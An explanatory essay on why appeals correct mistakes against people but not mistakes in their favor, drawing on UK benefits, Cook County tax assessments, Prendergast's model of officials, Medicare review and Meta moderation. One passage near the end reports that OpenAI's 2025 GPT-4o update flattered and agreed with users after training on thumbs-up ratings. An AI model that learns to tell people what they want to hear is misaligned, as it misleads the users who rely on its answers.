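# Errors no one appeals: favorable mistakes, harm to third parties and people who do not know a decision was made

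## Which errors lead to an appeal and which do not

In an appeal, someone affected by a decision asks an authority to reconsider and change it. Convicted defendants appeal to higher courts, benefit claimants to tribunals, students to exam boards, and social media users to the company that removed their posts. Institutions that make decisions about large numbers of people rely heavily on appeals to find their mistakes. As software has taken over more of these decisions, lawmakers and researchers have made the right to contest them one of their main demands.

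Some mistakes are much more likely than others to be corrected on appeal. Someone who misses out on a benefit because of an official's mistake has good reason to complain, but someone who receives money through the same kind of mistake has no reason to, and a person who never learns of a decision cannot complain about it. Appeals therefore tend to correct mistakes against people and leave mistakes in their favor standing. People disagree about whether this one-sidedness is a fault and what anyone should do about it.

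### What has to be true before anyone appeals

Five conditions normally have to hold:

- The decision has an identifiable subject, meaning a person or organization it is about. Officials who set the threshold at which a fraud program flags a claim affect every claimant, but they decide about nobody in particular.
- The subject knows of the decision.
- The decision harms the subject.
- The subject believes it is wrong. The belief can be faint where appealing is easy. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who moderate online platforms, warns that a one-click process draws many more appeals, even when the odds are poor.
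- The rules allow the subject to complain. In court, lawyers call this standing.

Nothing on the list requires the decision to actually be wrong, so people appeal many correct decisions and leave many incorrect ones unchallenged.

The best-known account of how complaints arise comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the process into steps. A person recognizes that an experience has injured them (naming), holds someone else responsible (blaming) and asks them for a remedy (claiming). If the other side refuses, there is a dispute. The paper's example of a process that never starts is a population living downwind of a nuclear test site. Some of these people have cancer from the radiation and do not know it, so they have nobody to blame and nothing to claim. Shipyard workers with asbestosis were in a similar position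 as long as they took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath.

Most potential complaints end in these early steps, according to Felstiner and colleagues, so these steps determine both the size and the content of the official caseload. An injury nobody perceives never becomes part of it. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a companion article in the same journal issue, notes that in research surveys, too, many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded". Someone has to look for them, and Felstiner and colleagues suggested reading loan documents to identify house buyers with unfair contracts, or working from a known rate. If 30 percent of people exposed to a given dose of radiation develop cancer and only 10 percent know they are ill, the other 20 percent are ill without knowing it, even though nobody can yet say who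 they are.

Later research treats the sequence as less fixed. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* draws on 572 articles that apply or cite the framework and describes a process in which people can return to earlier stages. The point about perception still holds, because a person who goes back and forth over a grievance must have noticed the injury.

Felstiner and colleagues wanted to know why injured people stay silent, and they suspected that too few grievances are voiced. They defined an injury as any experience "that is disvalued by the person to whom it occurs". A claimant who is overpaid £80 a month is unlikely to disvalue the overpayment. The framework therefore doesn't cover people who stay silent because a mistake helped them.

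### One benefit system, four mistakes

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £79.2 billion on it in the year to March 2026. Claimants manage their claims largely online, and a machine learning model screens one part of the benefit for fraud. Suppose a tenant applies for help with rent.

In the simplest case, the department wrongly refuses that help. The tenant reads the refusal, loses money because of it and thinks it is mistaken. Under the *Social Security Act 1998*, a claimant may appeal such a decision to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. All five conditions hold. This is an unfavorable mistake, one that denies the subject something they are due or imposes something they do not deserve. Appeals suit this kind of mistake best. However, a schedule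 to the regulations, *Decisions against which no appeal lies*, excludes a range of administrative decisions from appeal, including some about the evidence a claimant must supply. Under the Act, ministers cannot use such a list to exclude decisions on the basic conditions of entitlement.

If the department instead pays the tenant for a higher rent than the real one, the mistake is favorable and the condition of harm is not met. The tenant may know about the payment and even suspect that it is wrong, but has nothing to gain by saying so.

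Some idea of the scale comes from DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), because a specialist team produces those estimates by checking a sample of claims, whether or not anyone has complained. Officials' own errors overpaid Universal Credit claimants by £610 million and underpaid them by £350 million. Officials do not lean toward generosity everywhere. On the State Pension their errors underpaid people by £390 million and overpaid them by £60 million, and the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives totals across all benefits that nearly match, at £1.1 billion over and £1.2 billion under. Appeals by claimants could therefore correct only about half of this official error by value, even if every underpaid claimant appealed and won. (The estimates concern awards, so they are a poor guide to how often the department wrongly turns people away altogether.)

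DWP estimated that it had overpaid £1.03 billion in Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, to people whose needs had changed and whom it would not reasonably expect to know that they should report the change. An overpaid claimant may have a grievance later, when the department takes money back, but by then the mistake has already been found without the claimant's appeal.

Formal work on contesting algorithms has the same asymmetry just below the surface. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write $d^*(i)$ for the decision that fits the truth about person $i$, such as whether $i$ would repay a loan, and $\hat{d}(i)$, in simplified notation, for the decision the system makes. They call a decision normatively contestable whenever

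$$\hat{d}(i) \neq d^*(i).$$

If 1 means granting the loan and 0 means refusing it, two kinds of applicant satisfy the definition: those who would have repaid but are refused ($\hat{d}=0$, $d^*=1$), and those who get the loan but will default ($\hat{d}=1$, $d^*=0$). But Freiesleben and colleagues want contestability to help people reach the outcome they desire, and the second kind already have the loan they wanted.

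If the refused tenant does not appeal, the landlord goes without rent. The landlord may know exactly what happened and think it wrong, but is a third party because the decision was about someone else. Under the Act, only the claimant and any other person named in regulations can appeal, so a landlord outside that group cannot. Lawmakers can extend the right to more people. As first passed, the *Social Security Act 1998* let both the employer and the employee appeal a decision about statutory sick pay or maternity pay, though Parliament has since amended this arrangement. Some online platforms also let third parties appeal. TSPA describes "reporter appeals", in which a user who reported a post can object when the platform leaves it up.

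A wrong award also harms third parties, because everyone who pays for it loses money. The loss is spread over so many people that each loses little. The full £610 million comes to less than £20 per taxpayer, and one tenant's excess rent to a tiny fraction of a penny. Letting these people appeal would make little difference, because they have no way of noticing the loss.

The last mistake happens before anyone decides about the rent. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance, and the department made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the tool, a classifier estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk score and isn't told that the model made the referral. The department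 mixes in other requests as a control group and presents withholding this information as a guard against bias. The employee therefore could not tell a claimant whether the model had selected their request.

If the model wrongly flags the tenant, the tenant is an unaware subject, and the condition that fails is knowledge. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, points to a general privacy policy that mentions artificial intelligence as one way the department may process data. The official record offers no distinct process for challenging the model. It states that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard", but *Decisions against which no appeal lies* (2013) lists decisions under the regulations on payments on account, with some exceptions. If the employee declines the advance, the tenant at least knows of the refusal. Civil Service World's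 *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* put those refusals at about 2,300 a year. A tenant whom the model flags and the employee then clears may notice only that the money came late.

The harm in that case is usually small, with a median delay of one day. Other screening is broader. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes a tool that gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score. A person can also know that a review is under way without knowing why it began. In Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, one man says that the demands for evidence put him under serious strain and that the lack of explanation made it worse.

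The department's fairness assessment found statistical evidence that the model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, even though those referrals were less often correct. No individual claimant could have seen that pattern. The model can also err by letting a fraudulent request through. The person who made the request then gains and the loss is spread across the public, so nobody is in a position to appeal.

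People can be unaware of a loss even when no algorithm is involved. The National Audit Office reports £3.7 billion of "unfulfilled eligibility", money that claimants could have received but did not because of their own errors, such as failing to report a change in their circumstances. This is about three times the amount claimants were underpaid because of officials' errors. The auditors do not count it as irregular because the law gives no right to the higher amount until the claimant supplies the information. Many of these claimants have therefore lost money but have no wrong decision to appeal.

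Many unfavorable mistakes also go unappealed even though the people affected know about them. Appealing takes time and money, some people fear the consequences, and others cannot work out how to do it. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the British anti-poverty charity CPAG, found that the digital design of Universal Credit keeps claimants from understanding decisions and their appeal rights. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) used a model of court appeals to show that higher courts play little role in correcting errors when litigants are sufficiently pessimistic. Simpler forms and free advice can help these people, but would not give the overpaid tenant a reason to appeal.

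### What an appeal system is for

How much this matters depends on what appeals are for. One purpose is relief, such as getting the tenant the rent money. A favorable mistake does not defeat that purpose, because the person it favors needs no relief, although the landlord and the claimant whom the model wrongly flags still go without it.

Appeals also respect a person's say in what happens to them. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) start from the worry that opaque automated decisions impede people's agency. They define contestability as providing information that a subject can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they limit it to unfavorable decisions. On this view, the overpaid tenant has not been disrespected. The person who doesn't know about a decision does have a complaint, because Huang and Grote leave it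 to the subject to detect the error, and nobody can look for errors in a decision they have not heard of.

Most of the disagreement is about what appeals can show about how often decisions are wrong. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people who can access the evidence behind a decision expose defects the organization would otherwise miss. But appeals are a skewed sample because, as TSPA notes, the people who appeal are mostly those who think a decision is mistaken and care about it. Their cases can therefore help an organization find possible errors, but they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

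Stewart's own data have the same limit, which Stewart partly acknowledges. All 168 legal cases in the study involve an adverse decision that somebody tried to contest, so favorable mistakes could not appear. Only 7 percent were mainly about a person not knowing why a decision went against them. Stewart warns against reading that as a sign that the problem is rare, since people who lack this information may never reach a court.

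Huang and Grote would not look to appeals for the error rate. They separate contesting a decision from justifying the use of a model, and they make developers and authorities responsible for showing that the model is reliable across everyone it assesses. If an authority does this, as DWP does when it samples benefit claims, it loses little knowledge from the skew in its appeals. If it relies on appeals alone, it could overpay people for years and receive only complaints about underpayment.

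Critics of appeals argue that people complain when they expect to gain, so correction by appeal pushes decisions in one direction and lets favorable mistakes accumulate. Defenders reply that this imbalance is right because appeals exist to protect people from institutions, and denying someone what they are due is worse than giving someone a windfall. Advocates of checking would keep appeals but also have authorities examine decisions nobody has appealed, either by opening cases on their own initiative (own-motion review) or by selecting them at random (random-sample review).

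## The case that appeals correct errors in one direction only

Critics of appeals rely partly on arithmetic. In an invented example, an agency decides 10,000 claims, granting 6,000 and refusing 4,000, with 300 mistakes in each group. The eligible people are the 5,700 who were correctly granted the benefit and the 300 who were wrongly refused it. They total 6,000, the same as the number of people who get the benefit.

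Suppose that 30 percent of the people the agency wrongly refused file appeals, and 60 percent of them win. That makes 90 appeals and 54 corrections. Nobody appeals a wrong award. Suppose also that 200 people the agency rightly refused file appeals, and 10 percent of them win.

| | Before appeals | After the 90 valid appeals | After 200 more from people rightly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards | 6,000 | 6,054 | 6,074 |
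| Wrong awards | 300 | 300 | 320 |
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 246 | 246 |
| All errors | 600 | 546 | 566 |

The 90 valid appeals leave the agency with fewer errors, and 54 people get money they are due. But before anyone appealed, wrongful denials and wrongful awards were equal in number, so the total number of awards was right. Now there are 54 more awards than eligible people. A charity that counts wronged claimants would see progress, while a finance ministry that tracks total spending would see it move further from the right level.

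The record of appeals contains 54 overturned refusals and no overturned awards. A manager who used this misleading record to measure accuracy would conclude that 1.35 percent of refusals and no awards are wrong, when the true figures are 7.5 percent of refusals and 5 percent of awards.

The last column shows 20 new mistakes. In the agency's files, they look just like the 54 corrections. Appeals still do more good than harm here. At a 10 percent success rate, 540 of the 3,700 rightly refused people would have to appeal before there were as many wrong reversals as right ones.

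In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, a machine learning model values homes for property tax. An owner who thinks the value is too high can appeal to the Assessor's Office and then to a Board of Review. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examined 3.7 million yearly valuations from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed 13 percent of them to the assessor, and half of those ended up lower. The Board raised the assessor's final value for 0.01 percent of parcels. It lowered the value for 36 percent of the parcels whose owners had already appealed to the assessor and for 4 percent of the rest, so its reductions outnumbered its increases by hundreds to one.

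In Chicago, the model undervalued homes in neighborhoods where prices had been rising fast and kept rising, and owners there had no reason to object to a low tax bill. Liu could detect these errors from sale prices, which are available whether or not anyone complains.

Even so, the one-way corrections had little effect overall. Across all the homes in Liu's sample of sales, including those nobody appealed, the two stages of appeal lowered assessed values by an average of 1.2 percent. The model had made assessments in Chicago fairer to owners of cheaper homes, and that gain was almost the same size before and after appeals.

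### What an official does when only one side complains

In the invented count the agency makes the same 600 mistakes whatever claimants do. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, built a model in which officials adjust to the complaints they expect. It runs in this order:

1. A claimant is due a benefit or is not, with equal probability, and knows which.
2. An official studies the case and forms a view that is right with probability $q$. Effort raises $q$.
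3. The official grants the benefit or refuses it.
4. The claimant complains or stays silent. Complaining costs next to nothing.
5. The head of the agency investigates with probability $r$, which can depend on both the decision and the complaint. An investigation always finds the truth. If the official was wrong, the agency reverses the decision and the official pays a penalty.

Prendergast considers claimants who want the benefit whether or not it is due, just as a lazy student would like an A as much as a hard-working one would. Such a claimant complains only after a wrongful refusal. If claimants instead wanted only the correct decision, they would report every mistake, and the agency could run well by investigating only complaints.

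The first of two resulting problems is that the agency lacks information about which awards are mistaken. It learns for certain from a complaint that it has made a mistake, but it learns nothing from silence after an award, because the claimant would be silent whether or not the award was correct. The agency has to check awards without knowing which ones are wrong, and most of the ones it checks will be sound. Prendergast compares this to a police chief who samples from everyone the force did not arrest to find the people it should have arrested.

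In Prendergast's main example, investigating with probability $r$ costs the agency $r^2/2$, so each increase in $r$ costs more than the last. The agency should then raise $r$ until it equals the chance that there is a mistake to find. After a complaint that chance is 1, so the agency should always investigate. After an award it is $1-q$, where $q$ is the chance that the official was right. If officials are right nine times out of ten, it is efficient to check one award in ten, so most mistaken awards go unchecked even if every official is honest.

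The other problem is a distorted incentive. Take an official who has looked at a claim and believes that the claimant is not due the benefit. Refusing is honest but may draw a complaint, while granting keeps the claimant quiet. An official who wants to avoid the penalty will refuse only if

$$(1-q)\times r(\text{refusal, complaint}) \;\le\; q\times r(\text{award, no complaint}).$$

The left side is the risk of refusing. The official's view is wrong with probability $1-q$, in which case the claimant complains and the agency investigates with probability $r(\text{refusal, complaint})$. The right side is the risk of giving in. An award made against the official's own judgment is wrong with probability $q$, but nobody complains, so the agency discovers the error only if it investigates anyway, with probability $r(\text{award, no complaint})$. The penalty multiplies both sides and cancels, so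 making it harsher cannot make officials honest.

If $q$ is 0.9 and the agency investigates every complaint, the left side is 0.1, and the agency must check at least one award in nine to meet the condition. Efficient checking covers only one in ten, which makes the right side 0.09, so the condition narrowly fails. Under these quadratic costs it fails for every $q$ below 1, because $1-q$ is larger than $q(1-q)$.

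An official who cared only about the penalty would then grant every claim. Half the awards would be wrong before any checking, and the agency would receive no complaints.

Information about mistakes can be missing even when nobody has a distorted incentive, and the unobserved mistakes can be the unfavorable ones. In the notation of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a lender computes a score $f(X)$ from what it knows about an applicant, accepts if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, and observes the repayment outcome $Y$ only for applicants it accepts. It therefore sees its favorable mistakes as defaults but cannot tell which rejected applicants would have repaid. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes a remedy in which the lender accepts some applicants its algorithm would reject and bears the losses to get the data.

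Defaults show a lender which approvals went bad, and appeals add information about wrongful denials, which it couldn't otherwise see. A benefits agency gets no signal like a default when it pays someone who isn't eligible, so its appeals and its ordinary records both miss that error. The criticism that appeals correct errors in only one direction is therefore stronger for benefits than for loans.

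### Why a well-run agency ignores some valid complaints

Prendergast's agency can see the temptation coming. It can either make refusing less dangerous or make giving in more dangerous, and the cheapest solution is a little of both. It leaves some complaints uninvestigated, even though it knows that every one of them is justified, and it checks more awards than it would if it only wanted to find mistakes. Under quadratic costs the best rates are

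$$r(\text{refusal, complaint})=\frac{q}{1-q+q^2},\qquad r(\text{award, no complaint})=\frac{1-q}{1-q+q^2}.$$

The table applies these formulas. Exactly half of claimants are due the benefit in every row, and an efficient agency would investigate every complaint.

| How often officials are right | Complaints investigated | Awards checked | Awards an efficient agency would check | Claimants who end up with the benefit | The same under efficient oversight |
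|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | 11.0% | 10% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 95.2% | 23.8% | 20% | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| 70% | 88.6% | 38.0% | 30% | 57.6% | 60.5% |
| 60% | 78.9% | 52.6% | 40% | 55.3% | 62.0% |

The distortion is trivial when officials have good judgment. It grows as their judgment gets worse, because an official who is often wrong has more to fear from a complaint and needs more reassurance before refusing anyone. The agency therefore does less about complaints against its weaker officials, although most people would want it to do more.

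Prendergast calls the result a bias against consumers, and it is one compared with efficient oversight. Claimants lose both when the agency ignores a valid complaint and when it catches a wrong award it would otherwise have missed. (The paper's expression for a claimant's chance of getting the benefit is actually the chance of a refusal, but the conclusion is right.) One-sided complaints therefore need not produce the lenient outcomes that critics fear, because an agency that anticipates the pressure on its officials can more than offset it.

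In every row, though, claimants as a group still get more than they are due, with more than half receiving the benefit. This surplus comes from missing information, because complaints lead the agency to nearly all the wrong refusals, while its checks find a much smaller share of the wrong awards. Fixing the distorted incentive removes some of the surplus.

The remedy also wastes investigations. If officials are right 60 percent of the time, they make 4,000 mistakes in 10,000 claims. Efficient oversight would correct 2,800 of these with 4,000 investigations, while Prendergast's agency carries out about 4,200 and corrects about 2,600. Officials' fear of refusing claims also slows decisions, because waiting for more evidence makes them more certain and less afraid to refuse. If effort improves officials' judgment too little, the agency does better to drop the penalties altogether, which removes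 officials' reason to give in but also their reason to work hard.

In a Chicago Booth article about the research, Prendergast recommended that agencies ignore valid complaints, within reason, and look harder where complaints are scarce. Prendergast (2016), in *Bureaucratic Responses*, went further and argued that agencies ignore the most credible complaints, because they give away services that an ordinary firm would charge for. But the 2003 model assumes that the agency can commit in advance to ignoring complaints. Once a complaint arrives, the agency knows that it has wronged someone and would do better to look into the case, so officials may not believe that it will ignore the complaint.

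The law can also rule the option out. A Universal Credit claimant can appeal to the independent tribunal whether or not the department is willing to listen. If every complainant is guaranteed a hearing, the only remaining way to keep officials refusing claims they think should fail is to check more awards. The share that must be checked rises only from 11.0 to 11.1 percent if officials are right 90 percent of the time, but it reaches two-thirds if they are right 60 percent of the time.

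Prendergast attributes this to the kind of decisions officials are given rather than to bad management. Societies leave a decision to officials when people can't be trusted to make it for themselves, as with arrests or exam grades, and for the same reason those people can't be trusted to report a mistake in their own favor. A police force therefore can't rely on complaints from suspects as safely as a department store can rely on complaints from customers.

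### How well the assumptions hold

Prendergast assumes that investigators never err. A footnote explains that this rules out nuisance complaints, in which a claimant who knows the refusal was right complains anyway, hoping the agency will get it wrong. The 200 extra appellants in the invented count either do this or sincerely misjudge their own cases. If these appellants can win, a complaint no longer proves that there was a mistake, and an official can suffer for a correct refusal.

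Investigators' errors increase this temptation. Suppose investigators are wrong one time in ten, whether or not the official was right, and everyone who is refused complains. An official with $q$ of 0.9 who refuses then has an 18 percent chance of a finding against them, instead of 10 percent. To deter that official from making an award instead, the agency would have to check about 22 percent of awards, twice as many as before.

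Some evidence suggests that reviewers err in favor of the people who appeal. The Cook County Assessor's Office complains that the Board of Review has undone its corrections by granting commercial appeals too freely, and it cites a study suggesting that commercial properties are undervalued after appeal. The office is a party to this dispute because the Board overrules it. Pappas (2025), in *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System*, estimated that appeals shifted nearly $2 billion in tax from businesses to homeowners over three years. That shift would not be an error if the original business valuations were too high, so the estimate doesn't prove error without independent evidence of what the buildings were worth.

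Reviewers may also be dishonest. *Consumers' Complaints, the Nature of Corruption, and Social Welfare* (2013) models officials whose supervisors may also be corrupt. In some cases in the model, adding honest supervisors helps only once their number passes a threshold.

The model's assumption that every wrongly refused claimant complains is shakier, and relaxing it weakens the case about incentives. If only 30 percent complain, as in the invented count, an official who refuses has a 3 percent chance of a penalty instead of 10 percent. The agency then needs to check only one award in thirty to keep officials honest, and efficient checking already covers one in ten. Under quadratic costs, officials have an incentive to avoid refusals only if about nine in ten wrongly refused claimants complain, and few real systems come close to that rate.

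An agency that checks even one award in a hundred would not meet the condition. The official cares how the chance of trouble after a refusal compares with the chance of trouble after an award, and if the agency never looks at awards, the second chance is zero. Any complaints about refusals then make an award the safer choice.

In Prendergast's model, a refusal that nobody complains about must be correct, so the agency never investigates one. In the invented count, 210 wrongly refused people do not appeal, and this policy would never find them. The people it misses may not be a random group. In Cook County, Liu found that owners of more valuable homes were more likely to appeal and more likely to succeed, while owners in neighborhoods with larger Black and Hispanic populations appealed less often. Liu could not observe how many of the owners who did not appeal had a good case.

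People other than the claimant sometimes complain. Prendergast notes that a crime victim can object when the police fail to arrest a suspect. The model is therefore limited to cases where the people harmed by a favorable mistake do not know about it or are too poorly organized to object. Prendergast's examples include unemployment benefits and unnecessary medical procedures.

The model also depends on officials fearing investigation, which Prendergast mostly assumes but gives a reason for. Even if an agency rewarded officials for correct decisions as much as it punished them for wrong ones, they would want to avoid investigations. Complaints direct investigators to mistakes, so the average investigation brings bad news. Prendergast also cites a fall in arrests after the Los Angeles police began investigating all complaints.

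Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, has hired companies that use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays a company a share of the savings when the company refuses a request that doesn't meet the coverage rules. CMS withholds the payment or takes it back if the patient or provider wins an appeal. When a provider resubmits the request, CMS may hold the payment for up to a year to make sure the refusal stands, according to National Law Review.

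When a company profits from refusals, one-sided appeals are useful because they counter its incentive to refuse, though their effect may be weak. If 30 percent of wrongly refused patients appealed and 60 percent of them won, as in the invented count, the company would keep its payment for 82 percent of its wrong refusals, unless something other than an appeal stopped it. Medicare therefore adds other safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, and the agency audits decisions and cuts payments to companies that make inaccurate ones.

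### When software makes the decision

A program that scores claims against a fixed threshold refuses the same claims however many people complained the day before, because complaints carry no penalty for it. In Prendergast's terms, the penalty is zero. For a human official, a zero penalty would remove the temptation to give in to claimants, but also the reason to make an effort. Software works the same without a penalty, so an agency that used it could investigate every complaint and check awards at the efficient rate, without having to distort either.

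People are as silent about a wrong award from a computer as about one from a clerk, so information about these errors is still missing when decisions are automated. Research on contesting algorithms does little to provide it, and neither does related work on recourse, which Freiesleben and colleagues describe as helping people who accept that a decision was correct but still want it reversed.

The people who run the software can reintroduce the distorted incentive. If managers judge the system by its appeals, staff may lower the threshold for granting a claim. In the example of 10,000 claims, a lower threshold might grant 300 more, 100 from eligible people and 200 from ineligible people. Wrong refusals would fall from 300 to 200, and if 30 percent of the wrongly refused still appeal, valid appeals would fall from 90 to 60. Wrong awards would rise from 300 to 500, bringing total errors from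 600 to 700. Managers would see complaints fall by a third even though the system was making more errors. The change of threshold would also apply to every claim at once, whereas an official who gives in to the same incentive affects one claim at a time.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows how quickly an operator can change the balance between wrongly removing posts and wrongly leaving harmful ones up. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, its staff set the policies, train the models that enforce them and check how they perform. In January 2025 the company announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said US enforcement mistakes had fallen by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75 percent. The second report describes the aim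 as reducing over-enforcement, meaning too many removals.

Meta also looks for errors of that kind by sampling content to estimate prevalence, which is how much violating material its users encounter. It reported that prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas during the first of those quarters. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* drew attention to the exceptions and noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the fall in mistakes. Because Meta presented the change as a matter of free expression, the episode is weak evidence that appeals can drive an operator toward leniency. It is better evidence that an operator needs a second measure, since without the prevalence estimates Meta would have had little to compare with its own count of wrong removals.

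That second measure also has faults. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise after Meta changed its reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples. The same report mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals, which users would soon notice. If a bug instead left up posts that should have been removed, the people who wrote them would have no reason to complain.

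Developers can also build complaints into the software. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* recounts that the company concluded its changes had weakened the main signal limiting this tendency, and withdrew the update. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the ratings alone may not have been enough.

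The parallel with Prendergast's official is close but incomplete. A claimant in Prendergast's model knows the award was a mistake and keeps quiet, whereas someone who gets a flattering answer from an AI model may believe it. Whether or not users believe the answer, they have no reason to press thumbs-down and may well press thumbs-up. An AI model trained on those ratings learns to tell people what they want to hear, even though, unlike the official, it faces no investigation or penalty.

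## The case that one-sided correction is right

Defenders of appeals can accept Prendergast's model and still deny that the imbalance is a fault. They reject the equal weighting in the invented count of 10,000 claims, where a wrongly refused claimant and a wrongly paid one each counted as one error. They also see no reason to judge appeals by how well they measure accuracy, because appeals were not set up to measure it.

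### Protection against an institution

Findley writes in *Innocence Protection in the Appellate Process* that the most fundamental purpose of a criminal appeal is to guard against wrong outcomes, above all the conviction of an innocent person. Benefit appeals have a similar purpose. An agency that has paid too much holds the file, employs the people who made the decision, and can often reconsider the case. A claimant who gets too little has none of these powers. The right to appeal partly makes up for this inequality, and on this view it should favor the person who uses it.

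Appeals could correct fewer errors against claimants if they also served as audits. If a tribunal that heard a complaint about underpayment also searched the claim for overpayments, some underpaid people would be afraid to appeal. If that fear halved the number of valid appeals in the invented count, the agency would correct 27 refusals instead of 54.

The argument explains why an appeal should help the person who brings it. It gives an agency no reason to ignore its other mistakes, because the agency can look for those without affecting anyone's right to appeal.

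### Blackstone's ratio

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Johnson notes in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* that nobody defends the exact ratio. Lawyers use the saying to express a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions.

Taken literally, the ratio sets a price. Suppose a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and let $p$ be the probability that the defendant is guilty. Convicting then has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$ and acquitting has an expected cost of $p$. Convicting is the better choice only if

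$$10(1-p) < p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91.$$

Defenders of one-sided correction apply the same reasoning outside the criminal courts. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit may leave them unable to pay the rent, while paying the same sum to the wrong person costs each taxpayer too little to notice.

Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, challenges the Blackstone principle. In Blackstone's time and earlier, death was the only penalty for many crimes, and Epps finds no compelling justification in that history for keeping the principle today. The main modern argument for it is that false convictions do more harm than false acquittals. Epps considers this argument incomplete because it counts only the harm that errors do in individual cases. In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, a reply to Johnson, Epps concedes that anyone who challenges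 such a settled view has a heavy burden.

Someone who accepts the ten-to-one ratio can still support reversing some wrongful acquittals. By that ratio, a procedure is worth having if it reverses twenty wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction it causes, but not if it reverses only five.

### Complaints as a cheap way to find errors

Political scientists make a similar argument about how the US Congress supervises government agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts "police patrols", in which Congress looks for problems itself, with "fire alarms", in which it waits for people to report them. According to *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994), McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress may be in control even when it seems to do little monitoring, because interest groups and constituents will complain when an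 agency misbehaves.

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) made the economic case for court appeals. The people in a lawsuit have information about whether the judge got it wrong, and appeals use that information. Because the higher court reconsiders only some cases, appeals may reduce mistakes more cheaply than improving every trial would. The argument also explains why the disappointed party starts an appeal, rather than the higher court choosing its own cases.

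In the invented count, reviewing appeals finds mistakes with less work than checking files at random. Of the 290 appeals, 90, or nearly one in three, came from people the agency had wrongly refused. Random checks would find a mistake in about one of every 13 refusals and one of every 20 awards.

Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* questioned Shavell's assumption that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial and draw no conclusion from the fact that someone appealed. The assumption matters because, in Shavell's model, only people with good cases appeal. A judge who relied on that would reverse without studying the file, and people with bad cases would then start appealing too. Shavell defended the assumption in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996).

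A bigger limitation is that alarms work only for people who have a reason to sound them. Hall and Miler (2008) describe alarms as coming from "disaffected interests", and Bawn warns that reports from the groups a decision affects are not always credible. In Bawn's account, regulation affects two such groups, those who benefit and those who pay, and one is often less organized than the other. An ordinary lawsuit also has two sides, and one loses whichever way the judge rules, so someone could appeal either kind of mistake.

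When an agency awards a benefit by mistake, no opposing party is there to complain. Relying on complaints is cheap, which is a good reason to use them where people make them, but it does not show that mistakes nobody complains about are rare or harmless. It also does not justify barring complaints from someone willing to make them, such as a prosecutor who has just lost a case.

### Why American prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal

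Unlike the overpaid tenant's award, a wrongful acquittal often has an opponent who strongly wants it overturned. The prosecutor knows about the decision and may be sure it is wrong, but in the United States prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal.

The ban on prosecution appeals against acquittals comes from the Fifth Amendment's double jeopardy clause, under which nobody may be "twice put in jeopardy of life or limb" for the same offense. The clause has bound the states as well as the federal government since 1969. *The Justice System in Jeopardy* (Steinglass, 1998), which argues against the ban, explains that jeopardy begins when the jury is sworn or, in a trial without a jury, when the judge starts to receive evidence. If the trial ends in an acquittal, the prosecution cannot appeal even if the judge made a serious legal error. A convicted defendant can appeal because of such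 an error.

Steinglass sorts the reasons that courts and scholars give into five groups:

- A second trial would put the defendant through more fear and expense, and perhaps more time in jail.
- Court proceedings have to end at some point.
- Repeated attempts make it more likely that an innocent person is eventually convicted. The prosecution could also use the first trial as a rehearsal and learn more from it than the defense does.
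- Defendants have an interest in getting their verdict from the tribunal that began the trial.
- Juries can acquit people who have broken the law, a power known as nullification, and appeals would weaken it. The Supreme Court has never explicitly accepted this reason.

In *Green v. United States* (1957), Justice Hugo Black combined several arguments for one-sided correction. He worried that the state, with all its resources, could wear a person down through "repeated attempts to convict".

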